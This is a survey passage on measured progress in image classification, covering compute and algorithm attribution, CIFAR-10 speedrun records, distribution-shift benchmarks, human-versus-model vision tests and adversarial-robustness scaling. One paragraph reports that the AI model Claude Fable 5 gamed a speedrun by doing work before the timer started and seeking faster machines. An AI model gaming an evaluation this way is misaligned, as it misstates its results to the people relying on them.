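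Dividing the credit for past progress is harder because the formula isn't a simple sum, so the effect of one change depends on what else has already changed. If three years pass and compute grows tenfold, starting from AlexNet, the predicted accuracy rises by 12.5 points. If the better algorithms come first, they add 8.1 points and compute adds 4.4. If compute comes first, it adds 5.8 and algorithms add 6.7. Neither order is more correct. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over all possible orders, which gives algorithms 7.4 points and compute 5.1.

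Erdil and Besiroglu did this for pairs of well-known models, and they included data as a third factor for pairs in which the number of images had grown. ViT-H/14 is the Vision Transformer that preceded ViT-G, and ResNeXt-101 is a 2017 model based on ResNet.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
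| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-H/14 | 30% | 45% | 25% |

Algorithms contributed most in the early years, while compute and data mattered more later, which fits the concern that recent gains have depended on spending. Most of the algorithmic contribution came from using compute more efficiently. The yearly improvement in the use of data, 0.019, is too small to distinguish from zero. Algorithms of the kind found so far would therefore help less if a shortage of varied images limits accuracy, as in the experiments with up to 100 billion image-text pairs.

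### Why the measured rates disagree

Both studies of ImageNet efficiency measured how quickly the compute needed for a fixed accuracy falls, but one found that it halves every 16 months and the other every nine. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to the accuracy level used. They used their own formula to estimate the rate at five levels.

| Top-1 accuracy | Time for the required compute to halve |
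|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, mostly because of the last row. The halving time hardly changes up to 80% accuracy, much as Hernandez and Brown found when they compared two accuracy levels. At 88%, older methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so any method that reaches that level appears to save an enormous amount. Under the formula, the methods of 2022 reach only about 88% with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, even with unlimited compute. The very short halving time at 88% is therefore a poor guide to how much compute further gains would need.

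A second problem is that some methods help only in large training runs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Karpathy gave a miniature Vision Transformer no more compute than a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits had used. It performed badly, although larger Vision Transformers later led the ImageNet rankings. Other modern techniques helped even at that small scale, more than halving the 1989 network's error without extra compute or data.

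*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested an estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed modern components from a small network one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the standard type of language network before 2017, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7. Even with other improvements taken from the literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scale.

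They then trained LSTMs and the Transformers that replaced them at several sizes. The Transformers' advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating the trends to 2023 compute budgets gave a total saving of 3,360-fold. Of this, 88% (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching to Transformers and better balancing network size and data, two changes whose benefit grows with scale. The largest network they trained had only 29 million weights, so the extrapolation is long, and small errors in the fitted slopes could change the total considerably.

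If a method's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern type of network with more compute every year, without inventing anything new after the first year. The network's efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at a constant factor of two when compared with an ordinary Transformer, which means no progress.

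Other researchers interpret similar evidence differently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, also tested whether algorithms had changed the slope of the scaling law and concluded that the effect was negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past improvements mostly favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed such methods because they expected to have more compute each year. If so, they might have found more savings at small scale had budgets stayed the same.

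The dispute affects how far gains can compound. Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that a laboratory gets the same benefit from a new method whatever its budget. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, and the same holds for vision, a halt in compute growth would also slow the algorithmic gains that were supposed to make up for it.

### What a fixed accuracy costs now

Competitions to train a classifier quickly or cheaply give direct evidence about cost. Stanford University's DAWN research project ran one called DAWNBench from 2017 to 2020. Its ImageNet target was 93% accuracy with five guesses per image, slightly below Karpathy's score of about 95%.

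| Date | Cost of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | $2,323 |
| January 2018 | $358 |
| March 2018 | $82 |
| September 2018 | $12.60 |
| March 2020 | $7.43 |

The cost fell 184-fold in the first 11 months, but only by another factor of 1.7 over the next year and a half. The starting cost exaggerates the early fall, because it comes from an entry submitted by the organisers, and another of their entries that month cost $1,113. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips also lowered the cost, and a count of operations would include neither. Prices can matter as much as methods. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) describes the entry of fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, but DAWNBench lists what appears to be the same run, at just under three hours, at $72.40.

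The DAWNBench figures for ImageNet end in 2020, but researchers have continued to compete on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. The usual target is 94%, which is also the human accuracy Karpathy reported in 2011. When fast.ai entered in early 2018, the leading entry took a little over an hour to reach it, and a fast.ai student soon cut this to six minutes on a single graphics processor. The later times in the table are for one Nvidia A100, a processor from 2020, with the two 2019 times converted from an older chip.

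| Year | Method | Time to reach 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Final DAWNBench winner | about 32 seconds |
| 2019 | Page | about 10.4 seconds |
| 2023 | tysam-code | 6.3 seconds |
| 2024 | Jordan | 3.29 seconds |
| by 2026 | Jordan, updated version | 2.59 seconds |
| by 2026 | Hiverge | 1.98 seconds |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.83 seconds |

If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the latest run costs about a tenth of a cent, compared with the 26 cents fast.ai paid in 2018. The saving is smaller for anyone who trains a single network, because some of the fastest programs need several minutes of preparation that the reported times exclude.

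The best CIFAR-10 system of 2011 scored 80.5% and used 26 times more operations than the program in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) needed to reach 94%. Better methods therefore removed more than two thirds of the errors while reducing compute, at a very small scale. In Jordan's tests, the largest single gain came from setting the first layer in advance to remove correlations between neighbouring pixels, which cut training from 18.3 to 8.0 seconds. Jordan also introduced a technique that mirrors each picture on every second pass instead of at random, so that the network never trained on the same version twice in a row.

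The gains from individual techniques do not simply multiply, so multiplying them may misstate future savings. One technique sets most layers to pass their input through almost unchanged when training begins. It saved three passes through the data when Jordan added it to a version that needed 21. Removing it from the final version, which needed only about ten, added nearly three passes, so the percentage saving was much larger in the faster program. In Gundlach and colleagues' language models, combining improvements gave a smaller gain than the product of the separate gains.

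An AI system set the latest record. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the company Fulcrum asked three models to beat Hiverge's time, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded. It trained the classifier on shrunken images first and full-size images later, a familiar technique on ImageNet that the public CIFAR-10 records had not used. The model also tried to lower its time by doing some of the work before the clock started and by looking for faster machines. After removing these effects and repeating the run 200 times, Fulcrum found an improvement of 7.6%.

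The training time needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore still falling well after parity, but slowly. It fell from 10.4 seconds in 2019 to 1.83 in mid-2026, halving a little less often than every two and a half years, compared with an estimated nine months for ImageNet. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because CIFAR-10 records measure time on a fixed chip while the ImageNet estimate counts operations. Fewer people also compete for the CIFAR-10 records, and such short runs leave little time to cut. Still, the records show that a nine-month halving time is not a general rule for image classification.

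Some of the savings may also be specific to the test. Jordan's program classifies six slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each picture and combines the answers. Without this step, its accuracy drops to 93.2%. But the alternating mirror technique also helped on ImageNet in the training set-ups where mirroring was useful at all.

Even with these efficient methods, higher accuracy takes much more compute. Jordan's programs need 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations to reach 94%, four times as many for 95%, and 20 times as many for 96%. Cutting the error from 6% to 4% therefore takes 20 times the compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 7. Jordan later cut the compute needed for 96% by more than half in *cifar10-airbench*, to about a tenth of what standard training uses. That saving would offset only part of the increase needed for the next step, since at the same exponent, going from 4% error to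 2% would take well over 100 times the compute.

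## Whether ImageNet gains carry over to unfamiliar images

Gains in ImageNet accuracy are useful only if they carry over to other images. ImageNet's training and test photographs came from the same searches, so a network can score well by learning patterns that occur in both sets but not elsewhere. A difference in kind between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on is called distribution shift. Researchers test for its effects with new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, with household objects in odd positions, with photographs from other countries or other lines of work, and with blurred, redrawn or outlined images. How well ImageNet gains carry over depends a good deal on which of these tests researchers use.

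### New photographs collected the old way

By 2019 researchers had spent almost a decade tuning networks against the same test photographs, and some of the progress might have been specific to those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a second test set, ImageNet-V2. They searched Flickr again for photographs from roughly the same years, had Mechanical Turk workers vet them under the original instructions, and drew 10,000 at random from those that passed.

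Every network did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Model | Original validation set | ImageNet-V2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet (public copy) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

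With five guesses per picture, the best network fell from 96% to 90%, which is close to the level of the 2013 contest winner.

Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, because a score on 10,000 pictures is uncertain by at most about one point. Tuning to the old test set is also an unlikely cause. If it were to blame, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they came at the end of the longest series of adjustments. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. A straight line describes the relationship well:

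new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original pictures came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues took this as a sign that returns were not diminishing, but that conclusion depends on how the gains are measured. From AlexNet to PNASNet, error fell by 61% on the original pictures and by 50% on the new ones. In log-odds, accuracy rose by 1.32 on the original pictures and 1.20 on the new ones. Progress carried over nearly in full, but the gains were larger on the new pictures only when measured in percentage points.

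The same team rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, on which humans scored 94%. A ResNet scored 93.5% on the old pictures and 85.2% on the new ones, while the best network of the time fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The best network made 75% fewer errors than the ResNet on the old pictures and 70% fewer on the new ones, so gains made after parity carried over to new pictures as well as those made before it.

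### Why the new photographs were harder

Recht and colleagues reproduced the original scores almost exactly when they kept only the easiest of their candidate images. A network's score therefore depends heavily on how strictly people filter the photographs, even when the source and instructions stay the same.

The team had tried to control for difficulty by matching the old and new sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its label. But with a limited number of votes per picture, this share is partly luck, and a picture that made it into the set on a lucky vote would often get a lower share from new voters. The new set could therefore be harder than its votes suggested. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this bias leaves only 3.6 points of the drop unexplained, according to Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of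 the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*.

Anzaku and colleagues put more weight on the larger share of new photographs that show several objects. They scored 315 networks, allowing each as many guesses as a picture has valid labels, so a photograph of a strawberry and an apple allows two. Under this rule, the gap between the old and new test sets shrank substantially. To check that the networks were not just guessing what usually appears together, the team also pasted two to nine unrelated objects onto a black background. Networks trained on only one label per picture could still recognise several objects at once.

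It is less certain how much of the drop this explains. Shankar and colleagues checked 1,000 pictures from each set by hand and found several valid labels on 30.0% of the old ones and 34.4% of the new ones. Even if a network failed on all the extra pictures, its accuracy would fall by only 4.4 points, though with samples this small, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about eight points. When Shankar's team accepted any correct answer, networks still lost accuracy on the new photographs, while the five people they tested did not. Crowded pictures and a quirk of the voting together probably explain most of the drop, but some of it seems to come from a weakness that people do not share.

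### Familiar objects in unusual positions

ObjectNet, introduced by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues in 2019, was designed to differ from ImageNet, whereas ImageNet-V2 was meant to match it as closely as possible. The researchers asked crowd workers to photograph objects at home and told them how to turn each object, where to put it and from what angle to shoot. The dataset contains 50,000 pictures, including some of chairs lying on their backs, and has no training set. It covers 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Networks of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

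Scores have risen considerably since then. Zhai and colleagues list 58.7% for BiT-L, a Google network from the end of 2019, 70.5% for their own ViT-G from 2021, and 72.3% for OpenAI's original CLIP model. The table shows these alongside ImageNet scores and adds an ordinary ResNet and *CoCa*.

| Model | Training | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet only | 76.2% | 32.6% |
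| CLIP | Pictures with text, zero-shot | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| BiT-L | Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 87.5% | 58.7% |
| ViT-G | Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 90.5% | 70.5% |
| *CoCa* | Pictures with text and labels, zero-shot | 86.3% | 82.7% |

BiT-L and ViT-G are almost level on ImageNet's reassessed ReaL labels, where neither has much room to improve. On ObjectNet, ViT-G made 29% fewer errors than BiT-L. A year later, CoCa made 41% fewer errors than ViT-G. Over roughly the same period, the best ImageNet score rose by about half a point, so that score alone doesn't reflect most of the field's progress between 2019 and 2022.

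The table also shows that the close relationship between old and new scores breaks down for CLIP. ResNet-101 and CLIP have the same ImageNet accuracy but are 40 points apart on ObjectNet. BiT-L beats CLIP by 11 points on ImageNet and trails it by 14 on ObjectNet. Recht and colleagues found their straight-line relationship among networks that all trained on ImageNet's own pictures. CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, so it could not learn patterns that help only on ImageNet. The measurement view predicted that models with equal ImageNet scores can differ widely. The steady fall in errors on ObjectNet fits the compounding view at least as well.

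This evidence is hard to interpret because whether an image is "unfamiliar" depends on what a model has already seen. ObjectNet's workers took their photographs for the test, so exact copies are unlikely to be in a training set collected earlier. But a few hundred million pictures from the web will include many chairs lying on their backs. Part of the progress may come from larger training sets that leave fewer things unfamiliar, rather than from models getting better at handling unfamiliar things. This may not matter to a user who wants the chair recognised, but it matters for forecasting, because some kinds of picture will stay rare however many people collect from the web.

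### Photographs from other places and other lines of work

Most benchmarks consist of pictures that researchers gathered to compare models. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt used six datasets that people had collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals photographed by automatic cameras or classifying satellite images. They fine-tuned networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on these datasets. On several of them, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better. For some tasks, changing how the training pictures were cropped, coloured or otherwise varied improved results when a better network design did not.

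The study shows that ImageNet accuracy was already only loosely related to performance on practical tasks when ImageNet scores were still rising quickly. One possible reason is that networks specialise too much in web photographs, as Abnar and colleagues' results on tissue samples suggested. The study did not include the most accurate networks, so it does not show whether the very large training sets used since 2021 changed this relationship.

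Models also struggle with geographic variation. Richards and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 100 models on two collections of household objects photographed around the world. As models improved on ImageNet, their accuracy rose up to 2.5 times as much on the standard tests of distribution shift as on these collections. Every model's accuracy varied between regions, by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the gap was more than three times as wide for the best models as for the weakest.

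The gap between regions can widen even as accuracy improves in both. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80% in one region and from 25% to 65% in another, the gap triples from 5 points to 15. Still, places whose photographs were already common in the training sets benefited disproportionately. Richards and colleagues removed more than two thirds of the disparity by retraining only a model's last layer on more representative pictures. This result and the experiments with 100 billion image-text pairs suggest that the choice of data is the main cause.

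### People and machines on distorted images

None of these tests measures human performance. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested people and models on the same 17 sets of altered images. Five sets each contain one kind of image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of an artwork, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other twelve each apply a distortion, such as blur or noise, at increasing strengths.

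Ninety people in a darkened room sorted images into 16 broad categories, such as chair, dog and airplane, making 85,120 choices in total. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut short further processing in the brain. The researchers did this to compare people fairly with networks that pass an image through their layers only once, so the human scores measure what people recognise at a glance.

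On most of the 17 sets, the best of 52 models were more accurate than people. A Vision Transformer trained on 14 million images beat the human average across all the sets combined. A larger training set helped most. Convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a Vision Transformer, the more powerful design, trained on one million. Learning without labels made little difference. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a classifier, did worse than ordinary networks on randomly damaged images.

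Equal accuracy can still hide different ways of seeing, and Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency. Take a person and a model that each get 90 of 100 images right. They agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes had nothing to do with each other, they would both be right on about 81 images and both wrong on about one, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Error consistency is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieve:

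error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Any two accurate observers agree most of the time, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two observers each misclassify ten of 100 images, they should agree on about 82 by chance. If they share five of their ten mistakes, they agree on 90 images and score (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. They score 1 if they share all ten mistakes, and 0 if they share only one, because they then agree on just 82 images.

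By this measure, models still differed considerably from people. The models mostly made errors on the same images as one another, even when they had been trained in very different ways. More training data brought them closer to people on some image sets but not all. Shankar and colleagues had also found that models and people failed on different images when tested on clean photographs. By 2021, models had therefore matched the accuracy of people who saw each image only briefly, but they still failed on different images.

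### Distortions ranked by human difficulty

An average over 17 sets has a weakness, which is that a given amount of blur and a given amount of noise may not be equally hard. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the same human data and put every distortion on a common scale, using people's own accuracy as the yardstick. They converted accuracy to log-odds and calculated

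score = (average on distorted images − average on clear images) / spread on clear images

where the spread is the standard deviation among people looking at undistorted pictures. Suppose people average 95% on clear images, which is 2.94 in log-odds, with a spread of 0.5. A distortion that brings them down to 80%, or 1.39, then scores about −3.1, whatever kind of distortion it is.

The 65 combinations of distortion and strength fell into four groups, from hardly different to hopeless. In the hopeless group, which had 11 combinations, human accuracy was not significantly above chance. An average that includes these combinations mixes real comparisons with pictures in which there is almost nothing to recognise.

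On the easiest images, models were typically more accurate than people. With moderate distortion, people agreed with each other about which images were hard more than any type of model agreed with them, though several of the models, when wrong, often chose the same wrong answer as a person would. With heavy blur, people were often more accurate than the models, so the overall lead that Geirhos and colleagues reported for models does not hold at every level of difficulty.

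Models trained on images together with text made the most human-like mistakes across the moderate and severe groups. The paper's abstract and introduction are inconsistent on whether convolutional networks or Vision Transformers came next. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues also found that an image's difficulty affected people's mistakes more than the kind of distortion did. Only four people saw each combination, so the finer differences between groups are less certain than the broad pattern.

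### Recognising an object by its outline

Heavy blur removes texture and fine detail but leaves the overall shape, and the most persistent difference found between people and networks is in how they use overall shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) reported that networks could use short stretches of edge and the way neighbouring edges meet, but seemed not to represent how the parts of an object fit together as a whole, which is critical for people.

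The gap has narrowed over eight years but has not closed. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the outer contour was the only clue to shape, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials. Five leading networks did so in 35%, and identified the texture instead in another 27%. The researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture, but gave the networks no such instruction. Even if texture answers are counted as correct, the networks were right in only 61% of trials, so the instructions cannot account for the whole difference.

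In a larger comparison published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report, describes the main conditions. Some images were black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. In others, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept its inner details but removed its usual contour. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

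This survey is stronger evidence than a test of five networks because it covers many designs and training methods. It is weaker evidence about future networks, since it can show that no existing network has closed the gap but cannot rule out that a larger one will. It therefore doesn't establish the claim in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) that the gap is structural and that more data or larger models cannot close it.

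Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes once from the first layer to the last, lean towards texture because of how they are built, and that more data or more varied training pictures will not change this. Kayyam, who works for the chip company BrainChip, calls for new designs that combine information from across the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that Vision Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, classified by shape more often than most standard convolutional networks, though still less often than people. The record ImageNet scores of 2021 and 2022 came from networks with Transformer layers, so a limit on purely convolutional networks would be weak evidence of a limit on the whole field.

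### How long people need to look

Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for a fifth of a second. Some images take longer to recognise, and in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* Mayo and colleagues (2023) measured an image's difficulty by how long people need to see it. They showed people images from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then asked what they had seen. An image is easy if most people recognise it after the shortest exposure, and hard if they need seconds. This measure stays the same when a new model comes out, unlike one based on a model's error rate.

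Both test sets contain few hard images. Nearly 90% of models' performance on such benchmarks comes from images that people find easy. This holds even for ObjectNet, which was designed to challenge machines. People recognize a chair at once even when it is oddly placed.

As images got harder, most models' accuracy fell steeply, while people who had enough time stayed about as accurate. Models trained on both images and text held up best, as in the later comparison by Xu and colleagues. Human parity on ImageNet is therefore mainly parity on images that people recognize without effort. People who have a few seconds to look have an advantage that would not show up in the contest or in a test that flashes each image for 200 milliseconds.

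The shortage of hard images also affects how to interpret the plateau, because even a large gain on those images raises the overall score only slightly. Suppose 5% of a test set are images that people need several seconds to recognise, and a new model cuts the error rate on them from 60% to 30%. That alone raises overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. On ImageNet, such an improvement would be hard to distinguish from better guesses at the disputed labels.

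## Images altered to mislead a classifier

Researchers can search for the change to a picture that is most likely to mislead a particular network. The change is often too small for most people to notice, whereas blur, odd angles and missing texture make a picture harder for any viewer. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes these adversarial examples as "malicious inputs designed to fool machine learning models", and notes that a picture made to mislead one network often misleads others. In early 2024, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, was close to 100% on the original pictures and about 71% on altered versions.

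### How small changes alter an answer

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. In the standard test, each value can change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. A change this small is hardly visible in any one pixel, but all the values can change at once, each in the direction that lowers the network's score for the right answer. Together, these thousands of small changes can make the network choose a different answer.

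*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes an ordinary network that classified 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the altered ones. To find out why, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed, say, a cat. The results still looked like noise to people, and they differed from one another in about 3,060 independent ways, while real photographs of one category differ in only about ten. If a network classifies such a vast range of images as cats, almost any picture of a dog lies close to one of them.

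Across 18 networks, those that were harder to mislead with altered images accepted a narrower range of images, though even for the most resistant network, the images it accepted varied along about 250 dimensions. This correlation does not establish cause and effect. An easily misled network will accept the starting noise after only a slight change, so the images it accepts will stay almost as varied as noise.

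### Training on the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, which Kurakin and colleagues extended from small problems to ImageNet. The network learns from altered pictures instead of only the originals. In symbols, training looks for the weights *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its label, *δ* the change to the picture and *L* the penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer. Each entry of *δ* must lie between −8/255 and 8/255. The inner part finds the change within that limit that raises *L* the most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower *L* on the altered picture.

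Finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so programs usually approximate it in ten small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that this increases the computation in each round of training about ninefold, from the equivalent of three passes through the network to about 27. Finding the change takes 21 of those passes.

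RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A network's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly under every attack. This score is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because an attack designed for a particular defence may succeed more often. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, AutoAttack succeeded at most 52% of the time against that defence, while a tailored attack succeeded more than 85% of the time.

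### A scaling law with a term for data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether larger training runs could close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million pictures each. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so the team used image generators to produce more. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 for a perfect match. The seven sets of generated pictures had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

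With *N* for the number of weights and *D* for the number of pictures, their main formula for the loss is

*L* = 6.69/*N*^0.24 + 9.89(1 + FID)^(−0.28)/*D*^0.23 + 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third is the floor, and lower-quality images raise it. They also make the second term smaller, so adding more of them helps less.

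The team converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × *L*

With perfect pictures and unlimited training, the minimum loss is 0.48 and the maximum accuracy is about 90%. With pictures from one of the best generators used, the minimum loss is 0.56 and the maximum accuracy is about 84%. An alternative formula gives a minimum loss of 0.52 for perfect pictures, or 87% accuracy, so the maximum accuracy is uncertain by at least a few percentage points.

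Progress toward the plateau is very slow. Training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, and if both grow in the best proportion, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.117. Halving that loss takes about 370 times as much compute, whereas halving the reducible error of Zhai and colleagues' fine-tuned ImageNet networks took about seven times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would require about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, which would take 25,000 of the leading chips of the time about 3,000 years.

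According to the formula, the previous leading method had used too large a network and too few pictures, and the team matched its accuracy with 20% less compute. Their largest network was trained on 500 million pictures, counting repeats. It classified 73.71% of altered images correctly, a record, and 93.68% of ordinary ones. Training it took more than 10²¹ operations, about a billionth of the estimate for matching people.

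### What people see in the altered pictures

The record-setting network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures after AutoAttack had altered them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify those pictures. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people would classify the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the scaling law levels off.

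Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the human errors to pictures that no longer fit their labels. They counted a picture as valid if two of the four people named it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, the alteration produced a recognisable object of the wrong category, which misled most of the people in the same way as the network. The rest showed nothing clear.

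The invalid pictures make up 7.3% of the test, slightly less than the tenth that people got wrong. Some of the difference is ordinary human error. The three people were 25% less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, which implies that they also misidentified 300 to 400 of the originals. The study was small, the participants knew its purpose, and the attacks targeted the network, not people. The close match between 90.46% and the formula's 90% is therefore partly luck, though judging by the examples, some of the "correct" answers are almost certainly wrong.

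When the team removed the invalid pictures, people's estimated accuracy rose to 96.46% and the network's to 79.49%. The gap was 17 points both before and after. The highest score the test allows is thus a separate limit from the compute needed to approach it. A better test could raise that maximum, as corrected labels did for ordinary images, but networks would still need either vastly more compute or better methods to match people.

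### Results since the forecast

The next record came within months and required no retraining. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) measured the average value of each internal signal in the record network over the training pictures, then replaced every value close to its average with the average itself. Small variations around the average carry little information about the object, but an attacker can exploit them. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

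That was still the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 score in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenger of 2026. Its method adds random noise to each picture and then smooths the result with a filter that preserves sharp edges, during both training and use. Combined with adversarial training, the method scored 74.32% with about 35% of the compute of the 73.71% network. A stronger version of AutoAttack that accounts for the randomness lowered the score to 73.00%.

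| Test | Work | Method | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Larger, better-balanced training | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Amini and colleagues | Change to the finished network | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stalder and colleagues | Noise and smoothing | 74.32% |
| ImageNet | Amini and colleagues | Change to the finished network | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* | A billion weights, a billion images | 71.0% |

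The forecast has held so far on CIFAR-10, where the record rose by only 1.6 points in more than two years and is well below 90%. But none of these results came from a much larger training run, so they hardly test the predicted plateau. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, which suggests that fewer researchers are competing.

Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of 10³⁰ operations also depends on the shape of the curve. Stalder and colleagues fitted a straight line to earlier results and found that each tenfold increase in compute added about 4.2 points. If that line continued, accuracy would reach 90% at about 10²⁵ operations, a hundred-thousandth of that estimate. At 10²³ operations, the line gives about 82% and the formula with a floor gives about 78% for the best generated pictures, so a run of that size could begin to show which is right.

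Better methods have reduced the loss of accuracy, but they help large networks less. Noise and smoothing raised a small network's accuracy by 9.0 points and the largest network's by 2.9. Stalder and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be nearing its limit, or that large networks learn to do something similar by themselves. At 74%, accuracy is still some way below its limit, so the second explanation seems at least as likely.

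More data also brings smaller gains for networks with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the limit can alter their answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of these networks, cites a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to guaranteed accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that each doubling helped less than the last, and that accuracy flattened when only training time increased.

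Progress on altered CIFAR-10 images has slowed about 15 points below the estimated human score. Further gains have become harder to achieve, as the flattening view holds, but closeness to human level cannot be the reason.

Results on ImageNet give more support to the compounding view. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reduces the computation needed by training lightly at first and intensively only at the end. This made it practical to go from about a million images to more than a billion. The network reached 71.0%, nearly nine points above the leaderboard's best. The scores are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10, because the standard limit on the attacker is stricter on ImageNet, at 4/255. Still, they show that scale was still helping on a test with far more varied pictures.

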